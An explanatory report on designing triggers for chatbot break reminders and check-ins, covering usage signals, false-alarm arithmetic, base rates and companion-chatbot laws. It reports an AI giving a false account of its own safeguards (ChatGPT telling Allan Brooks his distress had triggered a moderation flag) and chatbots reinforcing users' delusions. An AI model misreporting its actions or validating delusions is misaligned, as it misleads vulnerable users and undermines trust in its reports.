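# Choosing the trigger for break reminders and wellbeing check-ins in chatbots

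## What a trigger does and which signals are available

Some people talk with chatbots for hours at a stretch, and a few companies have begun to interrupt these conversations, usually with a break reminder (a message suggesting that the user stop for a while) or a check-in (a message asking how the user is, or whether the conversation is still helping). OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) reports that Anthropic released optional ones for its chatbot Claude in July 2026. Some laws now prescribe intervals for such interruptions. Each interruption needs a trigger, something that sets it off, and the choice of trigger determines whom the software interrupts and when.

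Suppose that at ten in the evening a woman opened a companion app, in which a chatbot acts as a friend, and it is now midnight. She has sent about ninety messages, most of them about a quarrel with her sister. In the past half hour she has asked five times, in different words, whether the quarrel was her fault. Her messages sound unhappy, but none of them mentions danger. Should the software interrupt her, and on what grounds?

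Suppose a user has been talking to a chatbot for two hours and ninety messages, late at night, and she sounds low and keeps returning to the same question. Any of these signals could trigger a reminder or check-in, but they point to different problems. The late hour suggests she is losing sleep, so a nudge towards bed might help. The recurring question suggests that the conversation has stopped helping, whatever the time of day. Her low mood may only be the result of a quarrel with her sister.

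No count that a simple program could keep would distinguish her from a man who has spent the same two hours and ninety messages repairing a spreadsheet. He has also asked one question five times, because the formula still doesn't work, and he sounds no happier than she does.

Real users vary just as much. Among the companion-chatbot users quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one wrote of losing track of time, another of talking to a character at night "when I should be asleep", and a third of feeling happy with each conversation. Heavy use alone, such as two hours of chatting, does not distinguish these users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, told the software that classified them that extensive use does not equal dependency and that the critical question is what happens when the AI is unavailable.

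### Signal, rule and intervention

Any design of this kind has three parts. The trigger signal is the measured quantity, such as minutes elapsed. The trigger rule specifies which signals to use, the threshold (the value at which the intervention fires), which intervention follows, and how soon it may fire again. The intervention is what the user then sees on the screen. For example, a rule for the midnight conversation might show a break reminder when a session passes 120 minutes and the local time is after 11 p.m., then show no more reminders for an hour.

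It helps to consider the signal, the rule and the action separately, because one can be good while another is useless. Allan Brooks spent nearly a month of 2025 in conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged him to believe, among other things, that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and reported that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages. Because this analysis came after the event, it shows that a usable signal existed, but not that anyone ignored an alarm. A signal also does nothing until a rule connects it to an action. When Brooks tried to report the episode, ChatGPT told him that his distress automatically triggered an internal moderation flag, which Adler counts among its false promises. Even a working flag might have changed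 very little if it only produced a pop-up that Brooks could close in a second.

The opposite mistake is to send a sensible prompt to the wrong people. Fortune (2026) described users whom Claude kept telling to go to sleep. Some found this thoughtful. Others found it annoying, including one who wrote on Reddit that it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. Fortune noted that Claude had no data about the person's usage. Advice to rest is good at midnight, but Claude gave it without any measurement that could distinguish night from morning.

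The choice of intervention can also depend on what the signal detected. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They suggest that when a user repeatedly hands emotional judgements over to the chatbot, a check-in should ask for the user's own view before the chatbot offers a recommendation. For users who treat the chatbot as the only one who can help, they suggest encouraging them to seek other sources of support. The study did not test these proposals on users.

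Nguyen and colleagues found behaviours associated with excessive reliance, such as seeking the chatbot out as a source of comfort, in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm visible in the text in 10.5%. A rule that fired at any single such behaviour would therefore have interrupted most of these users, including many with no visible harm. They argue for acting on patterns that recur and compound. That seems right, but transcripts won't show harm that happens away from the screen, such as lost sleep.

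Users can set the threshold themselves. In Claude's settings, they can schedule a nudge after a chosen amount of time or set quiet hours, and Anthropic describes both as reminders of the user's own preferences. This spares the designer from deciding how long is too long for someone they don't know. But it leaves out everyone who never opens the settings, and there is no particular reason to expect that people in trouble will open them.

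### The four main signals

Elapsed time is the number of minutes since the current session began. Measuring it requires timestamps and a definition of a session, but not the content of the messages. A company running a chatbot already has the timestamps, but outside researchers often don't. Nguyen and colleagues started with chat histories donated by 130 people, of whom only 63 had exports with usable timestamps.

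Message count is the number of messages in a session or conversation. Using it requires a counter and a decision about whether to include the chatbot's replies. The software can count messages without reading them.

Semantic repetition means expressing the same meaning again in different words. To measure it, software converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, and compares the new list with earlier ones. This requires the text of the messages and some record of earlier messages.

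Sentiment is the emotional tone that software assigns to a text. The output may be a score from negative to positive or a label such as sadness or anger. The software needs the text and usually the surrounding messages, since "great, thanks" can be sincere or sarcastic.

The clock and the counter record behaviour, as do tools against smartphone overuse. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes the common limitation of these tools as responding to the duration and patterns of app use instead of the user's internal state. Tracking repetition and sentiment is an attempt to get closer to that state, but it reduces users' privacy. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such monitoring could itself become surveillance, particularly if a company keeps the results as lasting profiles of its users or uses them to increase engagement.

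### Signals from outside the conversation, and plain statements

Frequency of use is how often a person comes back, such as the number of sessions per week. Change in use over time compares a person's current use with their past use, so a jump from one evening a week to seven stands out even when no single evening is long. Both signals require a history that links sessions to an account. They may also reveal problems that don't show in the text of one conversation. Nguyen and colleagues found only one instance of compulsive return in their whole collection, and suggest that usage patterns over time, together with users' own reports, may capture compulsive use better than transcripts do.

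A time-of-day trigger needs the user's local time, which a server in another time zone has to look up or estimate. An explicit statement of risk is a message in which the user says outright that something is wrong, for instance that they want to die or cannot cope. Detecting one requires access to the text but much less inference than scoring its tone. The guidelines in *Who's in Charge?* treat direct statements about dependence as strong indicators.

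### Sessions, prompts and breaks

A session is a stretch of use with no gap longer than a set number of minutes. That limit can determine whether a reminder fires. If the woman with the companion app put her phone down for twenty minutes to wash up, a thirty-minute limit would count one session of two hours, while a fifteen-minute limit would count two shorter sessions and a two-hour threshold would not fire.

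"Break reminder" and "check-in" describe the content of an interruption, not how hard it is to get past. A dismissible prompt is a message that the user can close at once. Claude's prompt is dismissible, since Anthropic lets the user choose "Continue". A forced break is a pause that the user cannot skip. Friction is the general term for any added effort or delay before the user can continue, and it ranges from a single tap to a locked screen.

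Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 friction designs from 24 earlier papers on interface design. Most of the designs required the user to contribute something, restricted access to content, or changed what the system presented. Chen and Gero then built six versions for a chatbot, including one that hid the reply again after fifteen seconds and one that answered only with questions, and tested them with 24 people doing short writing tasks. With all six, the tasks took more time and effort than with an ordinary chatbot, and people felt more strongly that the writing was their own.

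Chen and Gero also considered making users wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because a long lockout seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling punitive. This is only a partial argument against forced breaks, because they wanted people to stay involved in a task, and they allow that delays may suit designs meant to discourage continued use. A break reminder is meant to do roughly that, at least for the next fifteen minutes.

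### Just-in-time adaptive interventions

Health researchers have worked for years on a similar problem, deciding when a phone should offer help to somebody trying to stop smoking or gambling. Their solution is called a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a programme that uses changing information about a person to decide whether and when to step in, and what support to offer. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues set out the standard framework, most fully in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (2018).

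The framework distinguishes the moments when the software makes a choice (decision points), the information it consults (tailoring variables), and the if-then instruction that links them to an intervention (the decision rule). It also distinguishes a near outcome, which the intervention should change soon after it arrives, from a distant outcome, which is the programme's purpose. In *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions*, Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris (2023) describe how they specified each part for two phone apps. The table compares one of these apps, for people who want to gamble less or quit, with an invented rule for the midnight conversation.

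| Part of the framework | Gambling app (Dowling and colleagues) | Invented chatbot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distant outcome | Less severe gambling symptoms | Adequate sleep over the coming months |
| Near outcome | No gambling episode soon afterwards | The session ends within fifteen minutes |
| Decision points | Three partly random times a day | Each new message from the user |
| Tailoring variables | Self-reported craving, confidence in resisting, and hopes of what gambling will bring | Minutes elapsed and local time |
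| Intervention options | Short exercises from a set of 53, or nothing | Break reminder, or nothing |
| Decision rule | If the person is available and reports a vulnerable state, offer matching exercises | If the session exceeds 120 minutes and it is after eleven at night, show the reminder |

For break reminders and check-ins, the tailoring variable corresponds to the trigger signal, and the decision rule to the core of the trigger rule. The distinction between near and distant outcomes is more useful. A reminder may achieve the near outcome of getting people to close the app but fail on the distant one, because they stay awake doing something else or reopen the app ten minutes later. A designer who records only whether the session ended will miss that failure.

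These programmes deliberately include doing nothing as an option. *Advancing mobile health interventions*, from the University of Michigan's d3c, describes them as avoiding an intervention when it is unnecessary or potentially harmful. The gambling apps have a "snooze" function for when support would be inconvenient, unsafe or unwanted. Dowling and colleagues report the argument that support at such moments may do harm by wearing down people's willingness to use the programme.

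Similar worries shaped the timing. A craving can change from one minute to the next, but an app that asked about it every minute would drive its users away, so Dowling and colleagues chose one prompt each in the morning, afternoon and evening, and none at night, knowing that they might miss chances to help. The stop-smoking study described in *Missing data in microrandomized trials* had a decision point every two hours of the waking day and used self-reported stress as its tailoring variable. A chatbot can check its signals at every message without asking the user anything, which removes the burden of measurement, though acting on those signals still interrupts the user.

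The framework carries over to chatbots better than the results do. Dowling and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which people given these interventions did better than people on a waiting list by 1.65 standard deviations and better than people given other treatment by 0.89, both large differences. But the two gambling apps, for example, are for people who already want to change their gambling, whereas the woman at midnight opened her app to talk about her sister. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed 62 such interventions and found that 55% relied solely on what people reported about themselves. A chatbot maker who infers a user's state from message logs is therefore using a kind of data that most of these interventions did not use.

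### Four measures of whether a trigger is right

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases in which the trigger fires, and specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it doesn't. A trigger that fires in every session has 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, and one that never fires has the reverse. Lowering a threshold generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

The base rate is the share of users or sessions in which the harm is present. It is a property of the population, not the trigger. Positive predictive value is the share of interruptions that reach someone who is being harmed, and it depends on the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. If a trigger moves from a companion app where the harm is fairly common to a general assistant where it is rare, a larger share of its interruptions will reach people who are not being harmed, even if its sensitivity and specificity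 stay the same.

Nguyen and colleagues' study shows how much the frequency of the target messages can matter. One detector, designed to find claims that the chatbot alone could meet the user's needs, scored 0.957 out of 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. In the test sets, one message in five was a real example. In the full collection, human readers had marked 16 such messages among 12,726 from users, or about one in 800. Nguyen and colleagues had fixed the proportion in the test sets so that they could compare detectors fairly, and they caution against reading the scores as estimates of positive predictive value at the rates found in real use.

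## Naming the harm and counting false alarms

A designer must decide what counts as a harmful case before calculating any of these four measures, and "wellbeing" is too broad to settle that. The woman who is still typing at midnight may lose two hours of sleep tonight. Over the next few months, she may also stop confiding in her friends and take every quarrel to the chatbot instead. The chatbot needs only a clock to warn her about lost sleep, but a clock can't show whether she has stopped confiding in her friends.

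### Five harms and how fast they develop

The table lists five harms that a chatbot maker might want to prevent, each with an event that somebody could in principle observe. The warning times are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Harm | Event that would count | Time course | Possible warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | The user falls asleep much later than intended | One night | An hour or two |
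| Delusional belief | The user acts on a false belief despite clear evidence against it, or a clinician diagnoses psychosis | Days to weeks | Days, if the software links conversations |
| Suicidal crisis | The user attempts suicide, or states a plan or intention to die | Sometimes months of build-up, then minutes in which to respond | Minutes after a plain statement, perhaps longer from earlier messages |
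| Emotional dependence | The user cannot cope when the chatbot is unavailable, or gives up friends, work or sleep for it | Weeks or longer | Weeks, from the history of use and the user's own account |
| Loss of skill | The user does a task worse without the chatbot than before they began using it | Probably months | Little or none from chat data, since only a repeated test would show it |

Lost sleep is the easiest of these to define, but it is still hard to observe because the software records when the last message arrived, not when the user fell asleep. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that researchers should follow people after a conversation and record, among other things, how they slept that night. They count disrupted sleep among the harms that can occur even when nothing in the text looks unsafe.

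The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Morrin and colleagues describe a minority of users drifting towards such beliefs over days or weeks. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who reached an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a girl of 13 who arrived after seven days of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. Her parents then found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. Drugs had set off the man's episode, and the girl had a mild fever, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause in either case. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, cautions that reports like these cannot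 establish that a chatbot caused or worsened a psychosis.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, but the median conversation contained only 14. A rule applied to one conversation at a time would mostly have evaluated short exchanges, so an early warning of this harm probably depends on linking a user's conversations over time.

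Once a user writes that they intend to die, the designer may have only minutes to respond, but a suicidal crisis can take much longer to develop. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. They also note that some of the highest-risk patients say the least. A user may therefore state their intent plainly only late in a crisis, or not at all.

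*Who's in Charge?* offers a usable scale for emotional dependence. At the mild level, people check the chatbot habitually or feel uncomfortable without it, but otherwise function normally. At the moderate level, they have difficulty functioning without it and become distressed when it is unavailable. At the severe level, they cannot function without it. This makes dependence hard to measure, because the clearest evidence appears when the chatbot is offline and the software cannot observe the user. The software must rely on what people say afterwards and on slow changes in how often they return.

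Loss of skill is the hardest harm to connect to any trigger. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 15 articles on the effects of handing mental work to a chatbot. Three were experiments, which indicated worse performance on later tasks, but nobody had yet studied the long-term effects. Losing a skill is also not always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after acquiring GPS. A break reminder would be a poor remedy in any case, because the problem is how the user divides work with the chatbot, and they may use it for only ten minutes a day.

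### Published base rates

Three sources give the most useful figures, and each counts something different. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of each of several problems. *Who's in Charge?* counts conversations in a set of 1.5 million from Anthropic's Claude.ai. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) counts patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

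| Group | Date | What counted as a case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Published October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Published October 2025 | Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Published October 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
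| Claude.ai conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Claude.ai conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Claude.ai conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Patients receiving mental health care | December 2022 to April 2026 | Notes describing chatbot use that worsened a psychosis | 0.013% |

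A small percentage of a huge service's users is still a large number of people. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, each 0.15% is 1.2 million, although some users appear in more than one group. OpenAI warned that its estimates, now more than a year old, could change materially as its methods and users changed. Diel and colleagues add that the estimates come from the company's own classifiers, which nobody outside the company has verified.

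The rates in these rows can't be converted into one another. One person may have twenty conversations in a week, so a rate per conversation could be higher or lower than the rate per user. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's figures, but the comparison is weak. Their figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians happened to record the problem over more than three years (28 of 215,712). OpenAI's figures give the share of all users who showed possible signs in a single week.

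The risk also varies widely with the subject of the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic.

Ordinary emotional use is far more common than any of these harms. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, cites earlier estimates of roughly 25% to 50%. If a third of users seek support and OpenAI's 0.15% show signs of heightened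 attachment, about 200 people seek support for each one who shows those signs. The surveys and OpenAI measured different populations over different periods, so this ratio is only a rough guide. But a trigger that responds to emotional conversation alone will reach many people who are using the chatbot without harm.

### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users in a week, and 0.15% of them are developing the harm the designer wants to detect. That makes 1,500 affected users and 998,500 unaffected ones. Assume, for illustration, that the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

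The detector fires for 80% of the 1,500 affected users, which gives 1,200 true alerts. It also fires for 5% of the 998,500 others, which gives 49,925 false ones. The positive predictive value is the true alerts divided by all alerts:

1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 49,925) = 2.3%

So about one alert in 43 reaches someone who is being harmed. OpenAI makes the same point by noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

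The next table varies the base rate and the specificity, and keeps the assumed sensitivity at 80%.

| Base rate | Assumed specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 95% | 1,200 | 49,925 | 2.3% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,200 | 9,985 | 10.7% |
| 0.15% | 99.88% | 1,200 | 1,198 | 50% |
| 0.07% | 95% | 560 | 49,965 | 1.1% |
| 0.07% | 99% | 560 | 9,993 | 5.3% |

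Better sensitivity would hardly help. A detector that caught all 1,500 affected users, still at 95% specificity, would have a positive predictive value of 2.9%. The false alerts come from the much larger unaffected group, so the designer has to improve specificity or look where the harm is more common. At a base rate of 8%, as in relationship conversations on Claude.ai, the original detector would have a positive predictive value of 58%. But that 8% includes moderate cases and mere potential for harm, so part of the gain comes from a looser definition.

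Moore and colleagues provide a check on whether these accuracies are realistic. They had a language model score every message in their logs, and two of them then read each message it had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags and 82 of 133 violent ones. Twelve mistaken suicidal flags in 391,562 messages imply a specificity per message well above 99.9%, which sounds much better than anything in the table.

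But a user sends many messages. If a detector has 99.99% specificity per message and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, which matches the 99% specificity per user assumed above. An explicit statement about suicide is also a much clearer target than emotional dependence. Moore and colleagues needed several rounds of revision to help their software tell roleplay from sincere statements. And checking the flagged messages doesn't show how many the software missed, for instance because a user wrote in euphemisms.

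False alarms also accumulate. If a detector with 95% specificity ran every week and its errors fell at random, 93% of unaffected users would receive at least one false alarm within a year. At 99% specificity, 41% would. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist who writes about despair. Most users would then be unaffected, but those people could find the chatbot very tiresome.

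### Cheap prompts and costly interventions

A positive predictive value of 2.3% means about 42 false alerts for each true one. The intervention is worthwhile only if it helps the one harmed user more than it burdens the 42 others combined. At 99% specificity, there are about eight false alerts for each true one.

A break reminder that closes with one tap takes each user a second or two to dismiss and may irritate them. Even a modest benefit could justify that, but the calculation cannot show whether there is one. Morrin and colleagues also warn that excessive interruption may make a chatbot seem intrusive and drive users away. The user's answer to a check-in adds evidence that the signal lacked, and the designer can require that evidence before any more drastic step.

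The same error rate would be very hard to defend for a forced break, a locked account or a message to a relative. Human review would also be difficult at this scale. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 51,125 alerts, a service with a million users would need about 4,260 hours of review a week, or more than 100 full-time jobs. The reviewers would also read the private conversations of 49,925 people flagged by mistake.

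Disruptive interventions can also harm people the detector correctly identifies. Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue with a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. Imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, and an unplanned disconnection on a crisis line can interrupt the process of calming someone down. They caution that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Still, it is a good reason not to force a break designed to prevent lost sleep on a user who has just mentioned suicide.

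### Why the outcomes are hard to measure

Measuring a detector's sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which users were harmed. For emotional dependence, researchers usually find this out by giving users a questionnaire. Diel and colleagues found that researchers had either adapted these questionnaires from older scales for smartphone, internet or social media addiction or written new ones, and that nobody had validated them against clinical assessments. Some also mix emotional dependence with practical reliance, so a programmer who cannot finish a job without the chatbot could score about the same as a person who cannot get through an evening without it.

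The older scales also have problems. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) notes that the most widely used questionnaires take their criteria from substance use disorders and combine the answers into a single score, an approach that recent evidence calls into question.

The choice of scale can matter more than anything else in the calculation. One survey in the review by Diel and colleagues classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent, about 500 times OpenAI's weekly figure for heightened attachment. If 76% were the base rate, 98% of alarms from the detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct, though no user would be better or worse off. A company that reports few false alarms should therefore also publish its definition of the harm.

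Chat logs alone cannot establish whether a user was harmed. Morrin and colleagues explain that two people can write similar sentences in very different states of mind. A user who regrets following a chatbot's advice may also never come back to say so, which is why *Who's in Charge?* treats its counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound. Medical records are also incomplete, because a case appears in them only if the patient sought care and a clinician recorded the chatbot use. Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate their transcripts, with consent, and that researchers link these to later hospital admissions, changes of medication and episodes of self-harm. Such a study could show whether a signal came before the harm.

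Diel and colleagues describe a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents at two points in time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. If that holds more widely, heavy use is often a sign of an existing problem, and ending a session early would not address the cause.

### Whether to call heavy use an addiction

Some users already call their chatbot use an addiction. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) examined 318 posts from a forum about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. They compared the posts with a common six-part model of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, it changes their mood, they need more of it over time, stopping distresses them, it conflicts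 with other things they care about, and they relapse after quitting. They found signs of addiction in the teenagers' accounts, along with lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied two Reddit communities concerned with harm from AI, one of them named ChatbotAddiction. They classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction and dependency, and 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. "Addiction" arguably describes these experiences better than "heavy use" does, since a person who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app has a problem that a count of hours would miss. The word can also direct attention to the product. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia account of research presented in 2026, suggests that chatbot design could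 be partly to blame.

However, neither set of posts can show how common the problem is. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues found theirs by searching for words such as "addict", "craving" and "unhealthy", so the posts they then sorted under the six components were already likely to fit them.

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of ChatGPT addiction, arguing that there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or impaired functioning. Scales modelled on drug use may also count enthusiasm or routine as symptoms. Diel and colleagues share the concern about treating neutral or even beneficial use as illness, and note that some people experience their bond with a chatbot as good for them.

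The two sides use different words, but both look for damage to a person's life. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe separating frequent from problematic use without a diagnosis, by looking for negative consequences, loss of control, and the displacement of activities that the person values. A check-in can include questions about all three. Using the word "addiction" in the message is much riskier. At a positive predictive value of 2.3%, telling users that they seemed addicted would be wrong for about 42 of every 43 recipients.

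## Elapsed time: what it measures and what the law requires

A reminder that reads "You have been chatting for two hours" cannot misdiagnose a user, because it describes elapsed time and not the user's state of mind. But the two hours can be wrong. Software records only events, such as a message arriving at 7:12, so a designer has to decide how to turn those events into a duration.

### Turning messages into minutes

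Clock time runs from the first message of a session to the latest one, including pauses. Active time leaves the pauses out, so it needs a rule for what counts as a pause. Forty seconds of silence probably means that the user is reading a long reply, and twenty minutes probably means that they have stepped away, but five minutes could be either, and a company that sees only the messages reaching its server has to guess. An app can also record when it is on the screen, which helps, although people sometimes leave phones unlocked and browser tabs open when they aren't using them.

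The invented log below covers one evening in which a fifteen-year-old boy uses a companion chatbot on his phone and laptop. Within each spell of chatting, he never goes more than two minutes without sending a message.

| Spell of chatting | Device | Length | Pause before the next spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00–7:12 p.m. | Phone | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 7:32–7:40 p.m. | Phone | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
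| 8:05–8:15 p.m. | Laptop | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 9:00–9:06 p.m. | Laptop | 6 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 9:56–10:00 p.m. | Phone | 4 minutes | None |

A user might chat for a total of 40 minutes, with three hours between his first message and his last. Software could report either figure, or something in between, depending mainly on the gap limit, the longest pause allowed within a single session.

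| Counting method | Longest session | Total for the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time, 15-minute gap limit | 12 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Clock time, 30-minute gap limit | 75 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Clock time, 60-minute gap limit | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Clock time, 60-minute gap limit, each device counted separately | 61 minutes | 105 minutes |

In the last row, the company hasn't linked his two devices, perhaps because he never logged in on the laptop, so his three-hour session splits into three shorter ones. Linking the devices requires an account. Adding up their separate totals instead can overcount, because someone who uses both at once would accumulate two minutes for every minute that passes.

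A daily total also needs a rule for when the day begins. If the day starts at midnight, a user who chats from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. has spent an hour on each of two days. If it starts at 4 a.m., the same user has spent two hours on one day, which is probably how they would describe it. The company must also know the user's time zone, and it cannot count time they spend on another company's chatbot.

### What the laws require

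Several laws now use elapsed time as a trigger, and most of them let the company decide how to count it. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require the company to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and some require it to repeat the disclosure during long conversations. Fewer mention breaks.

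California has passed two such laws. The first, SB 243, requires a company that knows a user is a minor to remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human (full text in California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The second, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. It limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) sets out Oregon's and Washington's provisions side by side.

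| Law | Users covered | Time rule | What the company must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | At least every three hours | Remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | January 1, 2026, until the end of the year |
| California, SB 1119 | Under-18s, or all users if the company does not determine their ages | One hour per session and two hours a day | Stop the user at the limit unless a parent has changed it | From July 1, 2027 |
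| Oregon, SB 1546 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | At least every three hours | Remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI | From January 1, 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | At the start and at least every hour | State that the chatbot is not human, with no break reminder | From January 1, 2027 |
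| Washington, HB 2225 | All other users | At the start and at least every three hours | State that the chatbot is not human | From January 1, 2027 |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | At the start and at least every three hours | State that the chatbot is not human | Already in force |
| China, measures on human-like AI services | Users of these services | After two hours | Remind the user of the time, and separately intervene on signs of dependence | Since July 15, 2026 |

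The same number of hours can therefore trigger quite different interventions. In New York and Washington, elapsed time triggers a statement of what the chatbot is, which might help a user who has begun to forget but doesn't suggest stopping. Under SB 243 and in Oregon, the message must suggest a break, but both rules allow a prompt that the user can dismiss. Adam's Law goes much further and requires a limit that the child cannot remove. Of the measures in the table, only China's add a second trigger, signs of dependence, to elapsed time.

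The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that Washington's law addresses breaks in another way, by restricting chatbots from discouraging minors from taking them. Adam's Law contains a similar rule. Without such a rule, a chatbot could answer "I have to go" with a plea to stay and undo the effect of a reminder within seconds.

Almost all the rules for minors depend on the user's age as well as elapsed time. SB 243 applies only when the company knows the user is a minor, so a fifteen-year-old who gave a false birth year may never see the reminder. Oregon's wording, "has reason to believe", probably requires companies to act on other clues. Adam's Law lets companies choose between determining each user's age and applying the children's protections to everyone. For apps, the first option will mostly mean reading an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system (Eichen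 and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company that chooses the second must apply the one-hour limit to every user until it has actual knowledge that the person is not a child.

Gluck suggests that the different intervals may lead some companies to adopt Washington's hourly notice for all their users. That would simplify compliance but apply a threshold chosen for children in one state to adults everywhere.

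### The gap in California in 2027

California's three-hour break reminder for minors is about to lapse. Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its first section removes the duties towards minors from SB 243 without setting a later date for the change. The new time limits do not start until July 1, 2027. From January through June, neither statute will require a break reminder or a time limit for children in California.

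SB 243's rules for all users remain in force during those six months, including the duty to maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm. Companies can keep their reminders voluntarily, and those that have already built them have little reason to remove them for six months. But parents who relied on the legal requirement to provide reminders will not have it during that time. Oregon's three-hour reminder requirement takes effect the same day California's ends.

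Another bill, SB 300, could have filled the gap. It would have amended the same section while keeping the three-hour reminder, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). The Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, the day before the Legislature finished its work on Adam's Law.

From July, Adam's Law requires "usage reminders" for children and a notice, repeated "periodically during extended interactions", that the chatbot is an AI. It doesn't restore the three-hour interval or set another one for either requirement. A three-hour reminder would be useless under the default settings because the child would reach the limit after one hour.

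### Applying the limits to one evening

SB 243 requires the reminder for "continuing" interactions without saying when an interaction stops continuing. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a user who steps away for several minutes to use the restroom is still in the same interaction or has reset the clock. If it takes a 60-minute gap to end a session, the boy in the log is due a reminder at ten o'clock, just as he sends his last message. If a gap of 15 or 30 minutes is enough, none of his sessions lasts three hours and he never receives one. Oregon's rule, in Gluck's account, refers to every three hours "of interaction", which a company might also read as three hours of accumulated chatting. His 40 minutes of chatting would then count towards a reminder several days later.

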